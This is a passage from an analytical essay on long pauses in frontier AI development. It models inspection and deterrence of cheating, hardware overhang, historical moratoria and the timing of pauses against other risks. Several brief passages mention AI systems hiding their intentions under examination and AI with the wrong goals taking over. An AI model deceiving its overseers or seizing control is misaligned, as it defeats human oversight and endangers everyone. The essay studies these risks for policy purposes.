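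Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. Each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 in an open race. Inspectors discover a secret project at random, at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

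So mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat who is caught loses about twice as much as a successful one gains.

As the follower's catch-up time (w) shrinks, inspectors have to find projects faster, which costs more. In the model, inspection that makes m discoveries a month costs each country 27m. A country gains 1.5 from pausing rather than racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspection deters cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months (0.383/0.0556). The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough inspection to prevent cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

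The date depends on numbers that Gan chose and describes as illustrative. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36. If it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery would bring the end forward to month 10.9. If the agreement also committed both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors could check this, it would last until month 25.5.

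Several other assumptions matter:

- Being overtaken, even briefly, has to be a disaster. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches expert-level AI first.
- The leader has a fixed 12 months in which it could cheat. If that period shrank too, the agreement could fail after about a year.
- Each country has to believe that the other would restart if it discovered cheating. If a race is extremely dangerous, a country might prefer to go on waiting, and the threat loses its force.
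- The countries don't renegotiate, and inspectors never raise false alarms.

The assumption that compute doubles every six months during a pause is the most doubtful, because a treaty could limit chip production. Gan also gives a formula for two equally advanced countries, where cheating pays off only if it produces a lead worth 12 months of full-speed work. In that version, the agreement lasts for

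(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(wγ) − 1)] months

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed, and w is the shortest warning time that the agreement can survive. The table uses this formula to compare fast and slow growth in compute, assuming the pause is planned to last well beyond the dates shown.

| Growth in compute during the pause | How long the agreement holds | If inspection costs half as much |
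|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (doubling every six months) | 12 months | 26 months |
| 1.4-fold a year | 42 months | 93 months |

With these payoffs, the agreement lasts the five years of a long pause only if governments both slow the growth of compute and make inspection cheap. The model's exact dates deserve little trust, but its mechanism is convincing and would also apply if better methods, rather than more chips, sped up secret research.

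### How large would the jump be?

The size of the overhang depends on how fast chips and methods improve during the pause. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halved every two years, a given budget would buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year, and about 29 times as much after ten years (1.4^10). Better methods would multiply this gain, even at the slow 1.5-fold rate used earlier for a pause that restricts research.

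| Increase in effective compute for the same money | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware, 1.4-fold a year | 5 times | 29 times |
| Better methods, 1.5-fold a year | 8 times | 58 times |
| Both together | 41 times | About 1,700 times |

Suppose that before the pause frontier compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, so that effective compute grew 12-fold a year. The 1,700-fold overhang from a ten-year pause would then equal about three years of ordinary progress, since 12^3 is 1,728. AI would still be far behind where it would have been without the pause, but three years of change could arrive in the few months that a large training run takes, leaving schools, courts and safety researchers very little time to respond.

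The jump could be larger if companies had spent the pause building data centres to run existing models, because a government could switch them to training. There are also good reasons to expect a smaller one:

- Investors would put less money into AI chips if nobody could train better models. Chipmakers would then have less to spend on research, although demand for phones, games and existing AI would keep some of it going.
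- Governments could limit production, or adopt the October 2026 proposal for chips that can't train frontier models.
- Many improvements in method only work, or only show their value, at large scale. In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant put the share at about 90%. If that is anywhere near right, researchers limited to small experiments would find far fewer of them.

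Plan A would probably create a larger hardware overhang than most pauses, because it lets compute grow quickly while trying to hold back better methods. Tom Davidson has called this a "dry tinder" problem, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The plan addresses it with a threat of mutual destruction, which would eliminate the accumulated compute if both countries carried it out. If they didn't, or if one side moved first, the winner would have more computing power than anybody has today.

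A failed pause could still have some value despite an overhang, because the safety research done during it would remain. In the clock model, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, but this figure is unreliable because it comes from fitting the model to a guess by the AI Futures Project. A pause that collapsed could still leave the world safer than an uninterrupted race if its research had been productive, but would probably leave it in more danger if it had produced only chips.

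Governments can avoid most of the jump in a planned restart by raising the limit in small steps. If the pause broke down instead, nobody would be able to require this.

### A pause that nobody lifts

Barnett thinks fear of the jump could keep a pause in place. As the overhang visibly grew, lifting the pause would look more dangerous each year, so politicians would extend it, making the overhang larger still. He adds that AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so if the law demanded proof that a new system was safe, developers might not be able to supply it for decades.

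In 2023 he put the chance of this outcome at between 10% and 50%. His estimate covers any legal restriction with no fixed end date that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, so it includes pauses that governments would eventually lift.

History offers examples on both sides:

| Moratorium | How it went |
|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests. |
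| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975, and most of the work resumed. |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | A review was due by 1990. The moratorium is still in force. |
| New genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union, 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers still grow hardly any of these crops. |
| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | A three-month halt turned into a complete phase-out, which ended in 2023. |
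| US funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Funding resumed under new rules in 2017. |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is the best evidence that a pause can end well. The scientists who asked for the moratorium wanted to get back to work, and soon agreed on what precautions different experiments needed. Later tests suggested they had overestimated the danger. AI developers would also want to get back to work, but they may find no comparable way to show that superintelligence would be safe.

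The European halt on GM crops is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Approvals restarted while the United States, Canada and Argentina were pursuing a trade case against the halt. But many European governments kept opposing the crops, and in 2015 the EU let member states ban their cultivation. Similarly, a government could formally lift an AI pause while its regulators kept refusing applications.

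The whaling moratorium supports Barnett's argument most directly. In 1994, the commission that runs it accepted a scientific method for setting safe catches, but its members never agreed to use it. Most of them had no whaling industry, so they lost almost nothing by extending the ban. The German case is less clear, because the country had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures.

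Barnett counts the 1958 halt in nuclear testing among the moratoria that became permanent, but its temporary breakdown is more instructive. The Soviet Union set off dozens of bombs within a few months of resuming, including the largest ever exploded. Its engineers had clearly kept preparing during the halt, and this overhang led to a burst of testing when the agreement failed.

Bans seem to last when few powerful groups lose by them. The largest technology companies, their investors and two armies would lose a great deal from an AI pause, so within the first ten years it seems more likely to break down than to be extended indefinitely. That could change later, once the companies had shrunk and most voters had lived their whole lives under the pause. By then, society would have used up most of the growth that today's AI can provide, and officials would be tightening the rules to keep up with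 better methods.

Antra thinks politics would make a pause "virtually impossible" to lift, and that people would cheat within a few years. The first problem makes the second more likely, because developers who expect never to be legally allowed to resume have more reason to carry on in secret. Honest companies would stay stopped while dishonest ones and intelligence agencies went ahead, and the public would know almost nothing about the most advanced AI. A credible way to end the pause would therefore help prevent both cheating and permanent stagnation.

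### Shutting down harder, or sooner

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, prefers a full shutdown to Plan A. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he thinks that people who work with AI on the alignment problem are likely to settle on wrong answers, and unlikely to listen if the honest answer is to stop. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. If he is right about alignment, a restart in 2040 would be a disaster however well governments had planned it, and a shutdown would be worth the risk that it collapses.

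A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed a way to make the collapse of a pause agreement less dangerous. The United States, its allies and China would destroy much of the existing stock of AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, and would disperse the teams who know how to build them. If the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another. The commenter argued that governments are much better at controlling factories than ideas.

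This would remove most of the hardware overhang and slow the clock. It would also be enormously expensive and do damage beyond AI, because the same factories make processors for phones and computers. A planned restart would take longer too, so governments would be choosing a pause of decades even if they didn't intend to.

In a reply, a commenter who is apparently one of Plan A's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised a problem with secret projects. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage because the legal projects would have far more chips. In a world otherwise without advanced chips, those 100,000 might form the most powerful cluster in existence. The commenter imagines such a project close to automating AI research in 2040 while talks about a restart drag on.

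The participant put the chance that spies would discover a project like that at over 70%. Even if spies missed it, the participant thought, its owners would have to build robots and weapons to make use of their AI, and other countries would notice. These are reasonable answers, though a 30% chance of missing the project is high if missing it could be fatal.

The proposal also relies on the hope that the world will improve during the pause. The participant expects a century of progress like Europe's since 1926, in which France and Germany went from enemies to close partners. But that century also included the Second World War, and a pause that began in 1926 and collapsed after 15 years would have restarted the race in 1941, in the middle of the war.

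Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues for pausing soon instead of waiting for the last safe moment. She points out that nobody can identify that moment in advance, and that governments would take a while to stop even after deciding to. She also thinks a pause would show people that their institutions can control technology. Many already dislike AI but believe nothing can stop it.

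Her critics reply, much as Dai's critic did, that practice doesn't always help. Governments learned a lot from Covid-19, but lockdowns also left many people more hostile to such measures. An early pause that let China catch up could likewise make people more hostile to pauses. One critic put the odds at about 50% that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

The way pauses end gives Grace another argument for pausing early. If governments stop while AI is well short of dangerous, a secret project has further to go, so inspectors have more time to find it. If the agreement collapses, developers also need longer to reach superintelligence, so society gets more warning. A pause at expert level gives safety researchers much better AI to work with, but one failure could lead to superintelligence within months. An early pause loses some of its advantage each year because of the overhang.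 After ten years, a jump worth three years of progress could close much of the gap to superintelligence that had made stopping early safer.

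## Under what conditions would a long pause do more harm than good?

When Alexander introduced Plan A in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, he gave a reason for not waiting too long that isn't in the plan's main text. He argued that each year of delay lowers the risk from AI, because researchers can make it safer, but also leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing birth rates and failing politics, which safe superintelligence could have dealt with. Eventually the falling risk from AI and the growing risk from these other dangers "meet in the middle", and by then the delay has gone on too long. Alexander worries little about the other dangers over the next five years, and thinks they allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

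A long pause could do more harm than good if superintelligence would deal with other dangers, because the pause would delay that protection. How long a pause can last before the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how fast the risk from AI falls and how fast the other risks add up.

### A model of the crossing risks

Let r be the chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe if development simply carried on. Let k be the rate at which a pause reduces that risk, so that after T years it has fallen to r × e^(−kT). Let h be the yearly hazard of irreversible social loss that restarting would have removed. The chance of a good outcome is then

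(1 − r × e^(−kT)) × e^(−hT)

The first part is the chance that the restart goes well, and the second is the chance that society reaches the restart without an irreversible loss.

The hazard h includes only dangers that a society couldn't recover from, and counts each one only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce it. A bad government that voters later remove is therefore left out. If a war that ended civilisation had a 1% chance of happening each year, and superintelligence would have halved that chance, the war would add 0.5 percentage points to h.

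A pause helps at first only if

h < kr/(1 − r)

Here kr is how fast the pause initially cuts the risk from AI. Dividing by 1 − r adjusts for the fact that other disasters can only spoil a future that AI would not have ruined anyway. When the condition holds, the best length for the pause is

T = (1/k) × ln[r(k + h)/h]

The table uses r = 20% and k = 0.2, so the risk from AI halves about every three and a half years. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome would be 80%.

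| Yearly hazard (h) | Best length of pause | Chance of a good outcome at that length | Chance after a 30-year pause | Length at which the pause is no better than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5 years | 93% | 86% | About 45 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 89% | 74% | About 22 years |
| 2% | 4 years | 84% | 55% | About 10 years |
| 5% | No pause helps | 80% | 22% | None |

At a hazard of 0.5%, any pause between 5 and 20 years gives at least a 90% chance of a good outcome, so planners have plenty of room for error in choosing its length. At 2%, a ten-year pause is already slightly worse than no pause.

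The point where the two risks are equal is only a rough guide to when to end the pause. With h at 0.5%, the accumulated risk from other disasters equals the remaining risk from AI after about eight years. But AI risk is still falling faster than the other risk is growing, so the best time to end the pause is two and a half years later.

In 2023, Alexander guessed that the risk from AI was about 20% and that the chance of a catastrophe or collapse within a century without AI was more than 50%. These guesses can replace two of the invented numbers. Spread evenly, 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year, which makes the best pause about nine years. Alexander expects the hazard to build up slowly, though. If it rose steadily from zero and still came to 50% over the century, the best pause would be about 15 years. Both figures assume that k is 0.2, that every such catastrophe would be irreversible,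 and that superintelligence would have prevented it.

The result is even more sensitive to r, the risk from AI. Belrose put this risk at 1% to 2%, in which case a hazard of 0.2% to 0.4% a year is enough to make any pause harmful. Lifland gives a near-full-speed race a 75% chance of ending in a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. If he is right, the hazard would have to exceed 60% a year. People who disagree this much about AI risk will probably disagree about pausing, even if they agree about all of a pause's effects on society.

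### Damage that society can repair

Most of the social harms in the earlier sections are reversible. Polarisation can ease, courts can recover their independence, and growth can pick up again. Reversible harms don't belong in h, but they can still undermine a pause by slowing safety research or making the restart more dangerous.

A recession might shrink research budgets, or an overcautious regulator might stop researchers from running the experiments they need. Suppose either one cut k from 0.2 to 0.05 while h stayed at 0.5%. A ten-year pause would give an 84% chance of a good outcome instead of 93%. With r at 20%, a pause helps only if k is more than four times h, so no pause would help if k fell to 0.02.

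A damaged society could also handle the restart badly. In the model, the risk from AI falls to 2.7% after a ten-year pause. Social decline would have to raise it almost sixfold, to about 16%, to cancel the whole benefit of the pause. It's hard to see how ruder politics or a weak economy could do that without something worse, such as a collapse of relations between the United States and China.

An undemocratic government at the restart might be bad enough to cancel most of a pause's benefit. Suppose superintelligence under such a government always leads to permanent tyranny. With the invented rates of democratic breakdown and recovery used earlier, a country that starts as a democracy has a 4% chance of being undemocratic after a two-year race and a 15% chance after a ten-year pause. Combined with the model's other risks, this gives a 77% chance of a good outcome for the race and 79% for the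 pause, so the pause gains almost nothing. With the lower rates based on Freedom House's record, the chance of a good outcome is 79% for the race and 87% for the pause.

A 30-year pause does worse than the race in both versions, at 65% and 73%. The comparison leaves out the damage a race could do to democracy, which may well be worse than anything that happens in ten ordinary years.

### The lives that delay would cost

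A pause could also lead to deaths that the model leaves out. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived longer. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, now takes these deaths very seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

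His paper considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of killing everybody was above 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that would be true only if the chance of killing everybody was below a third.

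People can also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay is almost the same as the one above, except that a person's own yearly chance of dying, 2.5%, takes the place of h:

T = (1/k) × ln[r(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The table shows the delays this formula recommends.

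| Share of AI risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 2% | None | None | 20 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

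The longest pauses are justified when safety research makes moderate progress. If research removes most of the danger within a couple of years, there is little reason to wait longer. If it removes hardly any, deaths from other causes during the pause outweigh the small gain in safety unless the danger is extreme. With moderate progress, each extra year reduces the danger enough to justify waiting, and this stays true for a long time.

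Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate and divides the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, no AI is capable enough to be launched as superintelligence yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when such a system exists and lasts as long as its developers hold it back. He expects safety research to go very fast for the first weeks or months of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their research. Progress would stay fast for about another year, return to its earlier pace for several years, and then nearly stop.

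The best policy in many of his scenarios is to move quickly through Phase 1 and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the length of the pause on test results, so a system could launch early if it kept passing but would have to wait if it kept failing.

In his analysis, giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people shortens the delay, because they have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would lengthen it. In one of his examples, if people expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90%, waiting 50 years would put their lives at less risk than waiting ten years does today. A pause at a fairly advanced level of AI might produce such a breakthrough, though new treatments would still need clinical trials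 before they reached most patients.

At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Barnett estimates that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to around a billion premature deaths among people now alive. That is more than the total number of deaths in ten years at today's rate, so it could be right only if deaths rose as the population aged or if the medical setback outlasted the pause. Even 620 million is close to an upper limit on the deaths a ten-year pause could cause, because some of these people would die in accidents or before a cure reached them even without a pause, and today's AI would still help medical research during one.

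The number is still enormous, and supporters of a pause shouldn't dismiss it. But extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. If superintelligence would have saved all 620 million, a ten-year pause would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to save as many people now alive as it lost. Using Barnett's figure, the reduction would have to be about 12 points. In the illustration above, the pause reduces the risk from AI by about 17 points.

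### Whose interests should count?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most. But in *Full speed ahead!* he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want apart from a long and pleasant life. Many people care about what happens to humanity after they die, and would be horrified by the offer of a thousand-year life in return for a large risk of killing everyone. Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

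Another critic found a disturbing consequence in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk of catastrophe to mean the share of humanity that dies when superintelligence launches. On that reading, killing 97% of people would be justified under the basic model if it let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that bargain. The example shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what a society should do, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

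Bostrom accepts some of this. He writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy, and he has told critics that its moral viewpoint is only one part of a more complicated view, a part he thinks is worth working out separately. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive today than on anyone who might live centuries from now.

He is probably right about governments, but a little concern for future generations makes the recommended delay much longer. With r at 20% and k at 0.2, his basic formula recommends about three years. One critic considered a case in which living people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With the same r and k, that sacrifice would lengthen the delay to about 11 years and reduce the risk at launch from 11% to 2%.

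Longtermists believe the distant future matters most, because so many people could live in it. On this view, a decade's delay in medicine is a tragedy for those who die but a tiny loss compared with extinction. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The calculation then excludes the death rate of individuals and includes only dangers to civilisation as a whole. If those dangers came to 0.1% a year, the best pause in the model would be about 18 years instead of Bostrom's three.

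Barnett also disputes the longtermist argument. He says that if AI systems replaced humanity, they might build an equally valuable civilisation, so a takeover would not deprive the future of value as a giant asteroid might. His critics answer that AI systems probably wouldn't care about the things that make human life worthwhile. Nobody knows enough about such a civilisation to settle this. Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, so even on his view a large enough risk would justify delay.

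If we give weight to both living people and later generations, which seems reasonable, the best delay would be between three and 18 years on these illustrative numbers. Justifying a pause of 30 years or more would require much more pessimistic assumptions about AI, or much more optimistic ones about everything else. The need for consent also supports some delay, since nobody could hold a serious worldwide debate in the year or two that a race might leave. But consent raises a problem for a long pause too, because many dying people would probably choose to take the risk of going ahead.

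### An early pause or a late one?

Bostrom wants to pause late, so that researchers can learn from more capable AI. But the earlier sections on democracy and enforcement support pausing early, because delaying the pause becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable.

In the model, the best achievable chance of a good outcome depends on r and on the ratio of h to k. Suppose that an early pause has a k of 0.1 and a hazard (h) of 0.5% a year, and that both are four times as high in a late pause. The best achievable chance is then 89% for either pause, reached after 14 years in the early one and less than four in the late one. If both last ten years, the chance of a good outcome is 88% for the early pause and 82% for the late one. So Bostrom's preference makes most sense for short pauses. A long pause at a late stage would be worthwhile only if faster research more than made up for the extra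 danger.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the timing in more detail. Its model covers an 18-month rush from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. In the model, some of the danger comes from using a capable AI and grows with each month of use. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI. A pause stops these steps, but the first danger keeps growing because the existing AI stays in use.

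A month of pause is therefore worthwhile if

(safety knowledge gained in the month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of standing still for a month)

This is true at the start of the rush, when the existing model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still to come. With an ordinary amount of safety research, it stops being true after about 16 months, because the existing model is then dangerous and little further development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

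If the developer moves its research computers to safety work, the best time for a 12-month pause is right at the start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is noticeably better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and half of what researchers learn early is out of date by the end. In that case, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. That gain is small given the risk of missing the right moment.

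The result counts against waiting until the last minute, but it doesn't show that stopping at the late-2026 level would be even better. Gan's rush begins only after AI has taken over software engineering. A freeze before that point would force researchers to work on systems that may differ a lot from the ones that matter.

Gan also stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research gives. If researchers learn nothing during a pause, it only adds danger. With the model's 0.5% hazard, a useless ten-year pause would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 76%, while ending it after a review at three years would limit the loss to about one point. Regular public reviews of what researchers have learned could therefore prevent most of the loss with little effort, provided governments are willing to act on a bad result.

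### How a badly made pause backfires

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make the restart more dangerous. If the rules exempted national security, for instance, AI work would move from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it and designers care more about weapons. A ban that covered only some countries would leave development to the least cooperative governments. Others would slow learning, for example if rules kept safety staff busy with paperwork without addressing the real dangers. A campaign could also radicalise some supporters or push AI companies into playing down the risks, making any sensible law harder to pass.

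A critic replied that many of these describe a pause failing to happen, so they are weak objections to one that works. That is fair for a perfectly enforced global pause. But governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance that it goes badly counts against trying.

How bad the failure would be matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose a planned ten-year pause collapses after five years. In the model, the risk from AI is about 7% by then, but an overhang and mutual suspicion could raise it again. If it rose above 18%, the failed pause would have been worse than none. If it reached 30%, planning a ten-year pause would do more harm than good when the chance of a halfway collapse was above about 52%. Governments could accept a higher chance of collapse if they had limited the supply of chips and agreed in advance how to slow down after a breakdown.

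The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is not very worried about a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. An international ban reduces the danger of a secret military programme at home, but if it stays in place after it is no longer needed, development cannot continue anywhere.

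The length of a unilateral pause should therefore depend on how far ahead the country is. In the 2023 debate described in Astral Codex Ten, supporters of a short pause reasoned that a country two years ahead could stop for just under two years. China is about half a year behind, so by that reasoning the leader could stop for about six months. In Gan's clock model, a leader can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Both limits are far shorter than the five years of a long pause.

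An exit rule has to deal with procrastination as well as fear. Bostrom compares this procrastination to that of somebody who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, leaders could find that waiting a little longer suited them, especially if they were healthy and expected to live for decades. Their successors could reason the same way. A rule that requires proof of safety would make the problem worse if, as Barnett fears, developers couldn't provide that proof. A better rule would set a level of risk that governments could accept, name the people who judge the risk, and require a new vote to extend the pause.

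### What to watch for

If a country pauses alone for longer than its lead over its rivals, nothing else in its plan can correct that mistake. Most of the other conditions are matters of degree, and a pause could still work despite a problem with one of them. The signs in the last column should appear within the first two or three years, early enough to change the pause's terms or restart development in an orderly way.

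| Condition | What makes the pause do more harm than good | What people could observe early |
|---|---|---|
| Who pauses | One country or alliance stops for longer than its lead, and a less careful rival reaches superintelligence first. | Rivals' new models match or beat the frozen ones. Researchers and investors move abroad. |
| Verification | A cheat can catch up before inspectors find the project and the other side responds, so the pause ends in a more dangerous race. | Countries refuse or delay inspections. Chip counts don't match sales records. Computing power grows faster than inspectors' budgets. |
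| Use of the time | Safety research reduces the risk from AI more slowly than other irreversible dangers build up. | Safety budgets shrink. Systems keep failing the same tests. Outside researchers can't reproduce claimed advances. |
| State of democracy | The country becomes likely to restart under leaders whom courts and voters can't remove. | Leaders ignore court rulings or interfere with elections. Officials use pause powers for unrelated purposes. Promised reforms miss their deadlines. |
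| Growth under the cap | A crash or long stagnation brings extremists to power, or AI replaces workers faster than governments can compensate them. | Investment collapses in the first year. Typical incomes fall. Extremist parties gain in the places that lost most jobs. |
| Exit rule | The pause has no test that developers could realistically pass, or a fixed end date that encourages countries to stockpile chips. | Governments postpone the first review. Nobody can say what result would allow a restart. Chip stocks rise as the end date approaches. |
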